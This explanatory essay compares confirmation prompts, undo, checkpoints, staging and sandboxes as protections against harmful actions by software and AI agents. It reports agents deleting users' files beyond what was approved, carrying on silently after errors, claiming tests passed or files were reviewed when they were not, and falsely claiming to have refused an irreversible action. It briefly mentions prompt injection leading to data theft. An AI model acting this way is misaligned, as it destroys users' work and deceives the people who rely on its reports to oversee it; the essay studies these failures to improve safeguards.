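# Undo, checkpoints and sandboxing as alternatives to asking for confirmation first

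## What do confirmation, undo, checkpoints and sandboxes each do?

Confirmation dialogs, undo commands, checkpoints and sandboxes are ways to protect people from actions that software should not take. A confirmation dialog requires the user's approval before the program acts, undo commands and checkpoints let the user reverse the action afterwards, and a sandbox limits what the program can damage. Ordinary desktop software uses all of these, and interface designers have long argued that a good undo command protects people better than an "Are you sure?" dialog. The argument has resumed because AI agents edit files, change databases, send messages and spend money for their users, and many of them repeatedly stop to ask permission.

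An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions through software tools, rather than only producing text. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses nearly the same definition. Each action begins as a *tool call*, a request from the agent to a program to do one thing, such as edit a file, run a command or send a message. The language model inside the agent cannot act on the computer directly. It writes the request, a surrounding program called the *harness* executes it and returns the result, and the model writes the next request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) notes that one session may include hundreds of these rounds. Because the harness sits between the model and the machine, it is a natural place to ask a question, save a copy or refuse a request.

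### One mistake, from request to discovery

Take a consultant who keeps a project folder on her laptop. One of its directories, "old", holds the only copy of her interview notes. She asks an agent to tidy the folder. With no safeguards at all, the afternoon goes like this:

- 2:00 pm. She types the request.
- 2:02. The agent takes "old" for clutter and issues a tool call to delete it. The command runs at once.
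- 2:05. The agent reports that the folder is tidy.
- 5:30. She looks for her interview notes and finds the directory gone.

A *confirmation* happens at 2:02, between the tool call and the deletion. The harness prompts a person to approve the action and doesn't run it until they agree. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, requests approval by default before it runs a command or modifies a file. If the consultant reads the prompt and remembers what she kept in "old", she says no and the deletion doesn't run.

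But she may not be able to tell from the prompt what is about to happen. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, and in 31 of them the approval prompt gave the user too little information because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. Or she may have stopped reading the prompts because of *approval fatigue*, the decline in attention when a person has to approve many actions, nearly all of them harmless. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of Claude Code approved roughly 93% of permission prompts, and that people pay less attention to each prompt the more of them they see. The 93% alone doesn't show inattention, because a careful reader would also approve nearly every request if nearly all were harmless. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions,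 similarly cautions that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than from growing trust. Perhaps better evidence is that some people avoid the prompts altogether. In 80 of the 290 reports, the user had let the agent's actions through automatically.

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued in *GoEx* that checking the result of an action is often much easier than checking the proposed action beforehand. The consultant may not know what a line of shell script will do, but she can see afterwards that a directory is missing. Letting actions run first only makes sense if the user can reverse a bad one or if the harm it can do is limited, so they paired the idea with undo and what they called damage confinement.

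Programs are usually confined with a *sandbox*, an enforced boundary that limits which files, networks and credentials (such as passwords and access keys) a program can reach. Someone sets it up before 2:00, and it takes effect while the command runs. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, a manual page for Claude Code, likewise distinguishes permissions, which determine whether a tool call runs, from the sandbox, which limits what a running command can reach. By default, a command in that sandbox can write only to the folder where the agent is working. This protects most of the consultant's laptop from changes, but not "old", which is inside the folder she asked the agent to tidy.

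Anthropic acknowledges the same gap in Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, which could still damage anything in the workspace folder the user opens to it. Cowork can also open a folder in a mode that lets the agent read and write but not delete. This would probably have saved the notes, but it would also have stopped the agent from deleting the real clutter.

Staging postpones the deletion. A *staged change* is one that the software has prepared and a person can inspect, but that has not yet taken effect. It takes effect at the *commit*. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem, YoloFS, that stages changes. With it, the agent would see a folder without "old" from 2:02 onwards, while the real folder stayed as it was. At the end of the session, the consultant would get a list of changes that included the deletion, and she could commit or discard them. The agent cannot commit its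 own work. Staging doesn't really avoid confirmation, since she still has to approve the changes, and a long list of them may invite skimming as much as a long run of prompts does. But she decides only once, and she reviews changes to files she knows rather than commands she may not understand.

The remaining safeguards take effect only after 5:30. *Undo* is any operation that a program offers the user for removing the effect of an earlier action. For files, undo often works from a *checkpoint*, a copy of some state that the program saves so that it can restore that state later. *Rollback* is the return to the saved state. If the harness saved the whole folder at 2:00, the consultant can roll it back and recover her notes.

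Whether the copy includes "old" depends on how the program makes its checkpoints. Claude Code takes one at every user prompt, but according to Anthropic's documentation, these track only edits made with the agent's file-editing tools. Restoring one would not bring back a directory that the agent removed with a shell command. Rollback can also undo too much. If a colleague corrected a spreadsheet in the folder at 4:00, returning the folder to its 2:00 state erases the corrections. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) reports this problem in controlled tests on text files, where unconditionally restoring a saved copy brought back the original contents and erased legitimate edits made after the agent's.

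If nobody kept a copy, the consultant can only resort to *compensation*, a new action that offsets an earlier one without erasing it. The standard example is a refund after a payment. She could write the notes again from recordings or memory, but they wouldn't be the same as the ones she lost. Some of the literature includes compensation in rollback. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), for instance, defines rollback as a return to a checkpoint together with compensating actions for any side effects that have already occurred. The distinction matters because a vendor who promises rollback in this broad sense may only be able to compensate for some actions, not undo them.

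### Someone has to notice

The entrepreneur Nick Davidov reported an incident much like the folder example. According to Mint's *Claude AI nearly erases 15 years of photos*, he asked Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop and approved its request to delete temporary Office files. The agent then deleted a folder holding 15 years of photographs. In a screenshot that Futurism quotes, the agent explained that its script had run a delete command on what it thought was a separate, empty folder. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* presents the case as an allegation.

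By Davidov's account, several safeguards failed in turn. The confirmation he gave was for different files from the ones he lost. The photographs were not in the trash, because the agent had used terminal commands. The new folder structure had already synced to other devices, and he had no backup from Time Machine, Apple's backup program. He recovered the photographs through an iCloud feature that lets users restore removed files within 30 days, which Apple pointed him to when he called for help. He called in time because the agent had reported the error immediately, and he said afterwards that it would have been "brutal to not know and let the recovery option expire".

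Undo can only reverse a mistake that somebody has noticed. The consultant found out at 5:30 only because she happened to need her notes. If she had not needed them until the following spring, the software's copy, which it kept for 30 days, would have been gone. Among the reports in which Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user was aware of the harm, 83% of users noticed at once, 10% noticed later and 8% did not notice. Security researchers, not the affected users, reported the cases in the last group. The share who notice at once is probably lower in ordinary use, because people who never notice that a file is missing don't write public reports about it. Users also can't count on the agent to tell them about the mistake, as it did for Davidov. In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

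A sandbox limits damage even if nobody notices the mistake. One report in the same collection describes an agent that tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory instead, because the shell reads that character as shorthand for the home directory. A sandbox that allowed writing only in the project folder would have protected the rest of the home directory. If the project folder was inside the home directory, the agent could still have deleted it, and a sandbox keeps no copy to restore.

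Sandboxes and undo provide different protection. A sandbox does not protect the project folder at all, while undo protects it only if the user checks the changes before the chance to reverse them runs out.

### The same folder, sent to a client

Now suppose the consultant asks the agent to tidy the folder and email the final report to a client, and the agent attaches the whole folder, including her interview notes. Her laptop isn't missing any files, and if she restored the 2:00 checkpoint or a backup, the client would still have the notes.

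Waghmare and Sufi set out three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever does the repair must already be able to write that state back without another person's help. And no outside party may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The deletion of "old" could meet all three conditions, given a good enough copy. The email breaks the third when it arrives, because it has an *external effect*, a consequence in a system or a person's mind that the agent's operator does not control. The consultant can ask the client to delete the attachment, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says an interface should offer remedies such as a follow-up message after an email is sent. Such a message is compensation, and how much it helps depends on the client.

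Protection therefore has to come before the email is sent. A confirmation that shows the recipient and attachments could provide it, and so could staging the email as a draft. A sandbox could too, but only if it covers the route the email takes. Claude Code's sandbox applies to shell commands and the programs they start, so an email tool that works some other way would need a separate rule. Patil and colleagues, whose running example is an assistant that sends a sensitive email to the wrong person, suggest letting the agent read mail but not send it.

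People who favour reversible execution still tend to keep confirmation for actions that can't be undone. *Parallax* (2026), a proposal for securing agents, makes saving state before any destructive action one of its principles, but recommends human approval for irreversible actions that affect outside systems. CJ Combs, a consultant interviewed in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, added an "are you sure?" step to a scheduling agent because it might set up a meeting with the wrong person.

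Irreversible actions may be a small part of what agents do. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic used Claude to classify tool calls, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This figure is rough because Claude judged each call separately, with little view of the customer's wider system, and whether a deletion is reversible depends on whether anyone kept a copy. Even if the true share were several times larger, a saved copy or a sandbox might still replace a confirmation prompt for most tool calls.

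The consultant could probably skip the confirmation before the deletion if a complete copy exists and she looks for her notes in time. Skipping the one before the email would be unsafe unless something else held the message back. For many other agent actions, it is less clear which confirmations these mechanisms can replace and what the drawbacks would be.

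## Why do interface designers prefer undo to a confirmation dialog?

Designers prefer undo mainly because of approval fatigue. Someone who has already clicked through fifty identical dialogs probably won't stop to think at the next one, and undo works even if they don't. The designers' argument is about people who operate their own software, where the same person gives the command and answers the dialog.

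### The argument from habit

The designer Aza Raskin made the best-known version of this argument in *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo*, published in A List Apart in 2007. His example is the "Are you sure you want to quit?" dialog. Users nearly always do want to quit, so they nearly always click "Okay", and after enough repetitions the click to quit and the click to confirm become a single gesture. Raskin sees this as habit rather than carelessness. Habits let people get through routine steps without losing their train of thought, and he thinks designers should expect them.

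The dialog fails in the rare case it was added for, when a user with unsaved work closes the program by accident. It looks the same as it always does, so the user clicks through it before having had time to think.

Raskin argues that a more intrusive warning would not help. A blinking screen and an unpleasant noise would only make people want to get rid of the warning faster. As long as the same click always dismisses it, they will learn to make that click.

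A designer could instead demand a response that can't become a habit. In the online game Guild Wars, for example, players must type a character's name to delete it. Raskin objects that the player then concentrates on the typing and not on whether to delete the character. He also finds forced typing slow and annoying, but concedes that this hardly matters for something as rare as deleting a game character. The claim about attention is perhaps the weakest step in his argument, because he offers no evidence for it and typing a name might just as well make a player notice that it is the wrong one.

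Raskin's solution is to drop the warning and let people reverse the action. When a Gmail user deletes a message, it disappears at once and a link to undo the deletion appears. The message also stays in the trash for a while. Google Calendar at the time asked for confirmation before deleting an event but could not restore it afterwards. Raskin sometimes deleted the wrong event and, without undo, could not find out which one he had lost. His rule is that "when a user is deleting their work, you always mean undo". He doesn't discuss payments or other actions whose effects lie outside the program.

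### Where the argument came from

Aza Raskin's father, the interface designer Jef Raskin, had made the point about habit in his book *The Humane Interface* (2000). As MeatballWiki summarises it, users who must keep confirming commands will either do so automatically or find the program obnoxious, so commands must be reversible. According to a 2001 Slashdot review, the book proposed one undo function for the whole computer, with the same gesture reversing the last action in any application. Raskin's "first law" of interface design, quoted in *Further Evaluation of VLEs using HCI and Educational Metrics*, is that a computer must not harm the user's work or, by doing nothing, let it come to harm.

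Earlier writers had a different reason for recommending undo. They wanted to make people less afraid of the computer. *Etude and the Folklore of User Interface Design*, a 1981 paper about a text editor, describes new users as so worried about making an error they can't repair that they become timid. The editor had an undo key to relieve this fear. Archer, Conway and Schneider treated reversal more formally in *User Recovery and Reversal in Interactive Systems* (1984). According to *Reflections on Undo*, their model of undo became one of the most influential. They also observed that "The nature of errors may change with experience, but their occurrence does not" (quoted in *Just Undo It*, 2024). If that is right, training won't remove the need for undo.

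Easy reversal is also one of the "golden rules" that the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman first listed in 1985. *The Eight Golden Rules of Interface Design* (Shneiderman, Plaisant and colleagues, 2016) still recommends it, and *8 Golden Rules of UI* reproduces the reason, which is again that it "relieves anxiety". But the rule on consistency allows a required confirmation for the delete command as an exception, provided that such exceptions are few.

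David Platt, in *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine* (2005), took a much harder line. Platt, who taught programming at Harvard, wanted no confirmation dialogs anywhere. He had never seen anyone read one, realise the mistake and click "No". That is an anecdote, and people who do catch themselves may not mention it, but he also gave several arguments:

- A user who misunderstood the original command will not understand it better when a dialog appears.
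- People start cars and put groceries on the checkout belt without confirming, because they can easily turn off the engine or return the goods.
- Users learn a new program by trying things, and undo lets them do so without lasting damage.
- Repairing the few errors that do happen takes less effort than interrupting everyone every time.

Platt thought the worst confirmations were those for actions the user could reverse anyway, such as moving a file to the Windows Recycle Bin. He argued that in a program with proper undo, emptying the bin would be the only destructive operation left, and he didn't want a dialog even there. People chose that command by accident because it sat next to another one in the menu, so he would have given it a special action, such as a click with a key held down. He thought it would be even better if the bin deleted old files automatically after a set period.

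### Objections to dropping the dialog

Guido van Rossum, who created the Python programming language, wrote in Artima's *Are Confirmation Dialogs Harmful?* (2005) that there were several arguments against Jef Raskin's view, especially in the extreme form Raskin tended to prefer, but he didn't list them. He praised Gmail for letting users restore a discarded reply, which he thought was clearly better than a confirmation dialog.

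Microsoft's *Confirmations*, a design guide from the time of Windows 7, accepts that people dismiss frequent confirmations without reading them and lists undo among the alternatives. It still recommends a confirmation before risky actions that have significant consequences or that the user cannot easily undo. MIT's *Reading 4* (2017), a text for an interface design course, calls undo "a far better solution than confirmation" but allows that operations that are very hard to reverse may deserve a dialog.

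Someone who agrees with the Raskins could answer that many actions are hard to reverse only because nobody has built a way to undo them. The MIT text gives the example of a program that saves drafts automatically, so it doesn't need to warn users about unsaved work when they quit.

Undo can't take back an email that has already gone out. A program can hold the message for a few seconds first, but once it leaves, the problem remains. Yet InformIT's *Bad UI of the Week* advises against a confirmation before sending, because people send so many emails that they would soon confirm automatically. So even when an action can't be undone, a dialog is worth adding only if it is rare enough, or informative enough, for people to read it.

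Microsoft advises designers to word a confirmation dialog so that it gives the user a reason not to proceed. If removing a program would have some unwanted consequence, the dialog should describe it and label the button "Uninstall anyway", since a user who has just chosen to uninstall will click a plain "Uninstall" without thinking.

Undo also needs users to notice the error, as Microsoft warns, and some errors are easier to notice than others. The MIT text distinguishes slips, such as clicking the wrong icon, from mistakes in planning. People who click the wrong icon will often notice straight away. The consultant who asks for "old" to be deleted because she has forgotten what is in it is making a planning mistake. She would confirm the deletion and see no reason to undo it, because it is what she asked for. A dialog that listed the interview notes could help her, and so could a message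 afterwards that named the deleted files.

Readers of A List Apart raised practical difficulties with undo. One used a shared text editor called Gobby, which had no undo, and sometimes deleted other people's text by accident. He wasn't sure whether everyone should be able to reverse his deletion or only he should, or what should happen if somebody had already typed in the same place. Prakash and Knister, in *A framework for undoing actions in collaborative systems*, designed a method that lets people reverse their own changes individually, but they accept that a conflict with another person's changes may prevent an undo.

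Another reader raised concerns about privacy, development time and storage. Someone who deletes sensitive data may want it gone, and a hidden copy defeats the purpose. A supporter of undo replied that the program could keep the copy for ten minutes and tell the user so. He added that people nearly always notice an accidental deletion within a second or two, so undoing only the last action would be enough. This is plausible for slips, but he gave no evidence, and it wouldn't have helped the consultant. He also suggested that programmers could save development time by not writing the warning. The reader who raised the concerns answered, more convincingly, that undo takes more code than a dialog.

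Designers also still use forced typing. Smashing Magazine's *How To Manage Dangerous Actions In User Interfaces* (2024) approvingly shows ConvertKit, an email-marketing service that makes customers type "DO IT" before they remove subscribers. Another company, Resend, makes customers type "DELETE" before they remove an API key, a credential that several of their applications may depend on.

### What experiments have found

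If Aza Raskin is right, people should quickly develop automatic responses to a dialog, and these should go wrong when the situation changes. Garaialde, Bowers and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Impact of Making and Breaking Interface Habits*, tested how such habits affect speed and accuracy. In the laboratory, 19 people each completed 240 trials. In each trial, they saw one of two pictures and pressed an arrow key to show whether its correct name was on the left or the right. The names changed sides at random for the first 80 trials, stayed put for the next 80, and changed sides at random again for the last 80. Nobody told the participants about the changes.

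The second study ran the task on participants' own phones for 78 days. About five times a day, a notification-like dialog prompted them to tap one of two images. Eighteen people took part, but the analysis covers only the 12 who finished the study and completed enough trials in the first phase.

| | Random positions | Fixed positions | Random again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, average response time | 1.16 s | 0.72 s | 1.18 s |
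| Laboratory, correct answers | 93.8% | 97.6% | 92.4% |
| Daily use, average response time | 2.49 s | 2.11 s | 2.41 s |
| Daily use, correct answers | 96.3% | 96.7% | 96.0% |

In both studies, people became faster when the positions were fixed and lost most or all of that gain when they were not. Accuracy changed significantly only in the laboratory. The results support the first part of Raskin's argument, since a few responses a day were enough to produce a habit. They are weaker evidence for the second part, because participants had to choose the right picture, not decide whether to go through with an action. Neither study included anything like a dialog to which the answer is "yes" a hundred times and then "no". Garaialde and colleagues suggest disrupting habits where an automatic response could do irreversible harm.

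Better evidence on whether confirmations catch wrong actions comes from hospitals, where doctors sometimes enter an order for the wrong patient. *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial with 4,028 providers and 901,776 ordering sessions. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, one group saw the patient's name, gender and age and had to click once to verify them, while a second had to type the patient's initials, gender and age before reaching the order screen. The control group saw no prompt.

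The single click reduced the odds of a wrong-patient order by 16%, and retyping reduced them by 40%. So Platt was wrong to call confirmation completely useless, at least here, although the click prevented only about one error in six. The result for retyping also counts against Aza Raskin's view that a warning people can't ignore is little better than an ordinary one. Retyping may have worked better because the doctors had to type the details that would reveal the error, whereas typing "DELETE" doesn't tell anyone which API key they are about to remove.

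The trial counted an error when a provider cancelled an order within 10 minutes and then placed it for a different patient within the next 10 minutes. It therefore counted only errors that providers noticed and reversed themselves. It is unknown whether the prompts also prevented unnoticed errors, which are more dangerous.

Later work found similar effects. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) reports 35% fewer such near misses in an eight-week pilot after one emergency department introduced retyping. Other changes can reduce them without a prompt. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, a study of more than 2.5 million orders, found significantly fewer wrong-patient orders when the record displayed the patient's photograph, which took none of the doctors' time. The study was not a randomised trial, so something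 else may explain part of the difference.

None of these studies directly compared confirmation with undo. Such experiments are hard to find, and there may be none. Two experiments in virtual reality come closest. *UndoPort* (2023) compared ways of moving around with and without undo, but had no confirmation condition. Participants in *Just Undo It* used undo whenever they had it and felt more successful, but they did not necessarily perform better. UXmatters' *"Are You Sure?" vs. Undo* (2020) recounts, without figures, one designer's experience with both. Everyone preferred his confirmations when he placed them next to the item, but performance was bad, and he switched to undo.

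### The cost of asking and the cost of undoing

Without a direct experiment, one can still work out what would have to be true for undo to be better. Six quantities matter:

- *p* is the chance that an action is wrong.
- *q* is the chance that a confirmation catches a wrong action.
- *s* is the chance that someone notices a wrong action in time and reverses it.
- *H* is the harm from a wrong action that stands.
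- *r* is the cost of reversing an action.
- *c* is the cost of asking once, including the interruption.

A program that asks first imposes the cost *c* every time, and it still lets through the wrong actions that the user fails to catch. The expected cost per action is

**c + p(1 − q)H**

A program that offers undo costs nothing when the action is right. When it is wrong, the user either reverses it at cost *r* or suffers the full harm:

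**p[sr + (1 − s)H]**

In an invented example, 1% of actions are wrong. A confirmation dialog catches 30% of the wrong actions, while users who have undo notice and reverse 90% of them. Each uncorrected error does $500 of harm, each reversal costs $10 and each question costs $0.50. Asking costs $0.50 + 0.01 × 0.7 × $500 = $4.00 per action on average, and undo costs 0.01 × (0.9 × $10 + 0.1 × $500) = $0.59.

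The result doesn't depend much on how badly people read dialogs. Even if users caught 90% of wrong actions, asking would cost $1.00, and they would have to catch more than 98% for it to be cheaper than undo. With the original numbers otherwise unchanged, undo is cheaper than asking whenever users reverse more than about 20% of wrong actions, far fewer than they do here. In general, if asking and reversing both cost very little, undo is cheaper when *s* is larger than *q*. Platt's argument is the special case in which *q* is zero, and then asking is never cheaper as long as reversing an action costs less than the harm.

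But if nobody can reverse the action, *s* is zero and undo costs $5.00, the same as no protection. Asking is cheaper, at $4.00, and Microsoft and MIT keep the dialog for this case. The choice therefore depends largely on *s*, which varies with how quickly people notice an error and how long the program can still reverse it.

A program can also use both. It then costs *c* to ask, and undo deals with whatever the user fails to catch, which gives c + p(1 − q)[sr + (1 − s)H]. The table shows this alongside the other two options:

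| Case | Ask first | Undo only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | $4.00 | $0.59 | $0.91 |
| No reversal possible | $4.00 | $5.00 | $4.00 |
| No reversal possible, and only 0.1% of actions wrong | $0.85 | $0.50 | $0.85 |
| The example above, with harm of $5,000 | $35.50 | $5.09 | $4.06 |

In the third case the action is irreversible, but asking still isn't worthwhile, because only one question in a thousand concerns a wrong action and the user misses it 70% of the time. This is roughly InformIT's point about email. In the last case undo usually works, but the harm is so large that asking is still worthwhile. *VAL* (2023) describes a program that combines confirmation with undo. Users teach it tasks in conversation, and it asks them to confirm its language model's interpretation, because an early error can spoil every later step. They can also press an undo button to return to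 the last point where the program asked for input.

The formulas also suggest that Microsoft's rule of thumb for ordinary confirmations is too simple. Under that rule, designers should remove a confirmation if users will give the same answer about 98% of the time, although Microsoft allows exceptions for safety. Doctors choose the right patient more than 99.9% of the time, and it may still be right to ask them. Columbia puts the error rate at 58 per 100,000 orders, and *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* cites 6.6 seconds as the time that retyping took in Adelman's trial. If each session contained one order, doctors would spend about 183 hours retyping details for every 100,000 orders and prevent around 23 errors, or about eight hours per error prevented. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a typical wrong order does, not on how often doctors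 answer "yes".

The model is simplified in three ways that matter. First, *q* is fixed in the model, but according to the argument from habit it falls as people see more dialogs. A confirmation that works well for one rare action may stop working once a program uses the same dialog for twenty common ones. Second, the figures for using both are right only if a user who misses the error in the dialog is as likely as anyone else to notice it later. Someone with a mistaken plan would probably miss it both times. Third, a reversal removes all the harm in the model, but it may not do so in practice if a colleague has already relied on the wrong version.

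It also leaves out how hard undo is to build. Platt says that doing it well takes an enormous amount of effort, and Mozilla notes that designers must find room in the interface for another control. Some substitutes are easier. The UXmatters designer found undo hard to add to databases, so his software marks an item for deletion and deletes it only when the user leaves the page, which means nothing is lost if the program crashes first.

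Suppose proper undo would cost $50,000 to build in the first example. It saves $3.41 per action compared with asking, so it would pay for itself after about 15,000 actions. An email program reaches that number quickly. A company whose customers rarely delete an API key might never reach it, which may be one reason to have them type "DELETE" instead.

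## Does the case for undo hold when an agent acts for the user?

The case for undo only partly holds when an agent acts for the user. People seem to read an agent's permission prompts about as badly as the designers would expect, which favors undo. But undo depends on somebody noticing the mistake, and users who didn't take the action themselves may not know it happened.

### Judging the result instead of the command

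In April 2024, Patil and colleagues applied the designers' argument to agents. They proposed that people should check an agent's results rather than its commands, and called this "post-facto validation".

The paper's main reason for checking the result instead of the code is that code is notoriously hard to understand. It compares checking the result to tasting a cake, which is probably a better test than checking the recipe. It also gives the counterexample of an audit report, whose recipient may prefer to check the process, presumably because a poor audit can still produce a good-looking report. The paper reports no experiment on whether people judge results more accurately than commands.

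For actions that can't be undone, the paper proposes damage confinement instead, in which users decide in advance how much they are willing to risk. They might accept the risk that an agent sends a pizza to the wrong address but not give it access to their bank account.

The prototype, GoEx, handled web services, databases and files. For databases and files, the user could choose between two methods of undo:

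- **Reversal.** The language model wrote a second command to reverse the first. GoEx could try out the pair on a copy of the folder, or on a small imitation of the database that the model also wrote.
- **Versioning.** GoEx relied on established software. It used Git, a program that records successive versions of a project's files, and database transactions, which the user could accept or cancel.

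Only versioning guaranteed a return to the earlier state, but an open transaction could keep other people waiting for the database. Such a transaction is also a staged change, which the user still has to approve.

Web services have no equivalent of Git. GoEx looked in a table for a request that would undo the action and, if there was none, had the model write one. It then recorded whether the reversal had worked, so that the model could be "wrong at most once". Even one error may be too many if the faulty reversal deletes something. For example, undoing a Slack message means deleting it, but a delete request may also specify how many messages to remove, so a wrong number could delete others. Developers who wanted more certainty could fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to those requests.

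The GoEx prototype had a rudimentary way of confining damage. It searched the user's prompt for the name of a service and released only the credentials for that service. An agent asked to send a Slack message couldn't access the user's bank account, but it could still message the wrong person.

### How carefully do people check an agent's requests?

Checking an agent's actions afterward is more attractive if people are bad at checking them beforehand. The 93% approval rate that Anthropic reported in May 2026 isn't enough to determine whether they are, because it doesn't show how many of the approved requests were harmful.

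Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. It also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, and treats the contrast as a sign that they click through the prompts. But I expect even careful users would show some contrast, because a plan contains many choices that people can reasonably disagree with, and a routine command may contain none.

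The same article has much better evidence from a coding study. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The decline fits the argument from habit, but habit can't easily explain why more than four in five testers approved the command even early on. Perhaps they didn't understand it, or didn't care because they had nothing of their own to lose in a test environment. Anthropic was also arguing for a feature that replaces most prompts with an automatic check. People working on their own projects might reject such a command more often, but they would have to do so far more often for the prompts to offer much protection.

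According to the same article, 62% of users have either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. Claude Code's sandbox is a more careful way to reduce prompts, and Anthropic credits it with cutting them by 84%. Experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often.

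### How an agent's error differs from a slip

People who delete the wrong email probably often notice at once, because they chose the message, clicked the button and saw the message disappear, and they know which one they meant to delete. Measurements of how quickly people notice such slips are hard to find.

An agent's user may have only one of these advantages, knowing what they wanted. In two examples Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user gave a reasonable instruction and the agent filled in the missing details wrongly. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a project's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the ones on their own computer. Another user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job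 with the most similar name without knowing whether it was the right one or even belonged to that user.

In one way, these errors are easier to catch than a person's own planning mistakes, which look right to whoever made them. If the consultant only asks for a tidy folder and the agent chooses to delete "old", she may well object when she sees it in a list of deletions, but someone has to show her that list.

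Undo is harder when an agent acts quickly and takes many actions. Patil and colleagues warn that users often see only the downstream effects, and by then the agent may have built more work on top of an error. The A List Apart reader who thought it was enough to undo the last action was thinking of slips. An agent's mistake might be the fortieth of two hundred actions, and some of the later ones may depend on it.

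Some errors also give no sign that anything went wrong. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested 640 code edits across 224 files, using several formats for specifying each edit's location. If the format quotes the text to replace and that text isn't there, the edit fails cleanly. If it gives line numbers and the file has shifted by one line, the edit goes in the wrong place. This corrupted 99.1% of files in the test without raising an error. The test doesn't show how often files shift in real use.

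### What people miss when they check the result

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, came close to testing post-facto validation directly. They gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and a coding agent that edited the file without asking. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks missed. The participants knew these checks covered only basic functionality.

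They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects. For 34 of the 43 they did not fix, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They readily noticed the problem when a check failed visibly.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required check, but often they reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds. The supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, but in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant.

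The success rate varied from 8% to 75% between tasks, so the overall 39% is a poor guide to other kinds of work. Still, the study shows a weakness in the cake argument. A result is easier to judge than a command only if the error appears in the part of the result that people examine. A missing folder is fairly easy to see if someone looks for it, but a billing program that ignores refunds can appear to work.

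### When the agent's report is wrong

Many users rely on the agent's summary of what it did and don't examine the result. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 such summaries from real sessions with the recorded actions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. Such claims often accompany real work. In one session, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the code to the wrong repository, so the user's request was unfinished.

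Agents also sometimes report work they never did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) includes an agent that reported "All tests pass" although it had run no tests.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents running on twelve models to review collections of files, tasks much like the audit report in Patil's counterexample. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent read nothing from at least one file. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, it either claimed to have reviewed everything or failed to disclose the gap. Undo doesn't help here because the problem is work the agent didn't do.

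False reports are more dangerous when they concern destructive actions. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes agents that carried out an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. A user who believes that claim has no reason to look for damage. An agent can also be wrong about what is recoverable. In 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit told a user that a rollback of his deleted database wouldn't work, but it did.

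It is unclear how often users' problems with agents involve misreporting. Of the users' accounts analyzed in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 10.3% involved an agent misrepresenting its actions. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, found inaccurate self-reporting in 22.6% of 16,118 episodes in which developers objected to something an agent had done. They also found that 90.5% of the episodes made extra work for the developers or reduced their trust but did no irreversible damage to a system. This is encouraging for undo, but the study includes only problems that developers noticed, and its automatic severity ratings matched experts' ratings only 64% of the time.

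### What logs and automatic copies add

One advantage an agent has over a person using a desktop is that its tool calls pass through the harness, which can record all of them whatever the agent later reports. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares an agent's report with this record. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same language model found only 60% when simply asked to look for such claims. A detector like this could catch some problems for the user, but it detects false reports, not bad decisions. It would raise no alarm if an agent deleted "old" and truthfully reported doing so.

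Giving people the log to read may not help as much. Participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) missed small but important errors when they read an agent's steps. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy. Some harmful actions also look normal in a log. Anthropic notes that if hidden instructions in a web page trick an agent into sending out private data, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

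The harness can also save copies automatically, so nobody has to predict which action will go wrong. Anthropic makes a similar argument for Claude Code's auto mode, which lets the agent edit files in the project folder without a safety check on each edit because people can review the edits through version control. *NaSh* (2025) suggests extending undo to outside services. Each service would offer a way to reverse a request where possible and state any limits, such as a deadline or a payment it won't refund. The companies that run these services would have to cooperate.

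### Which parts of the argument survive

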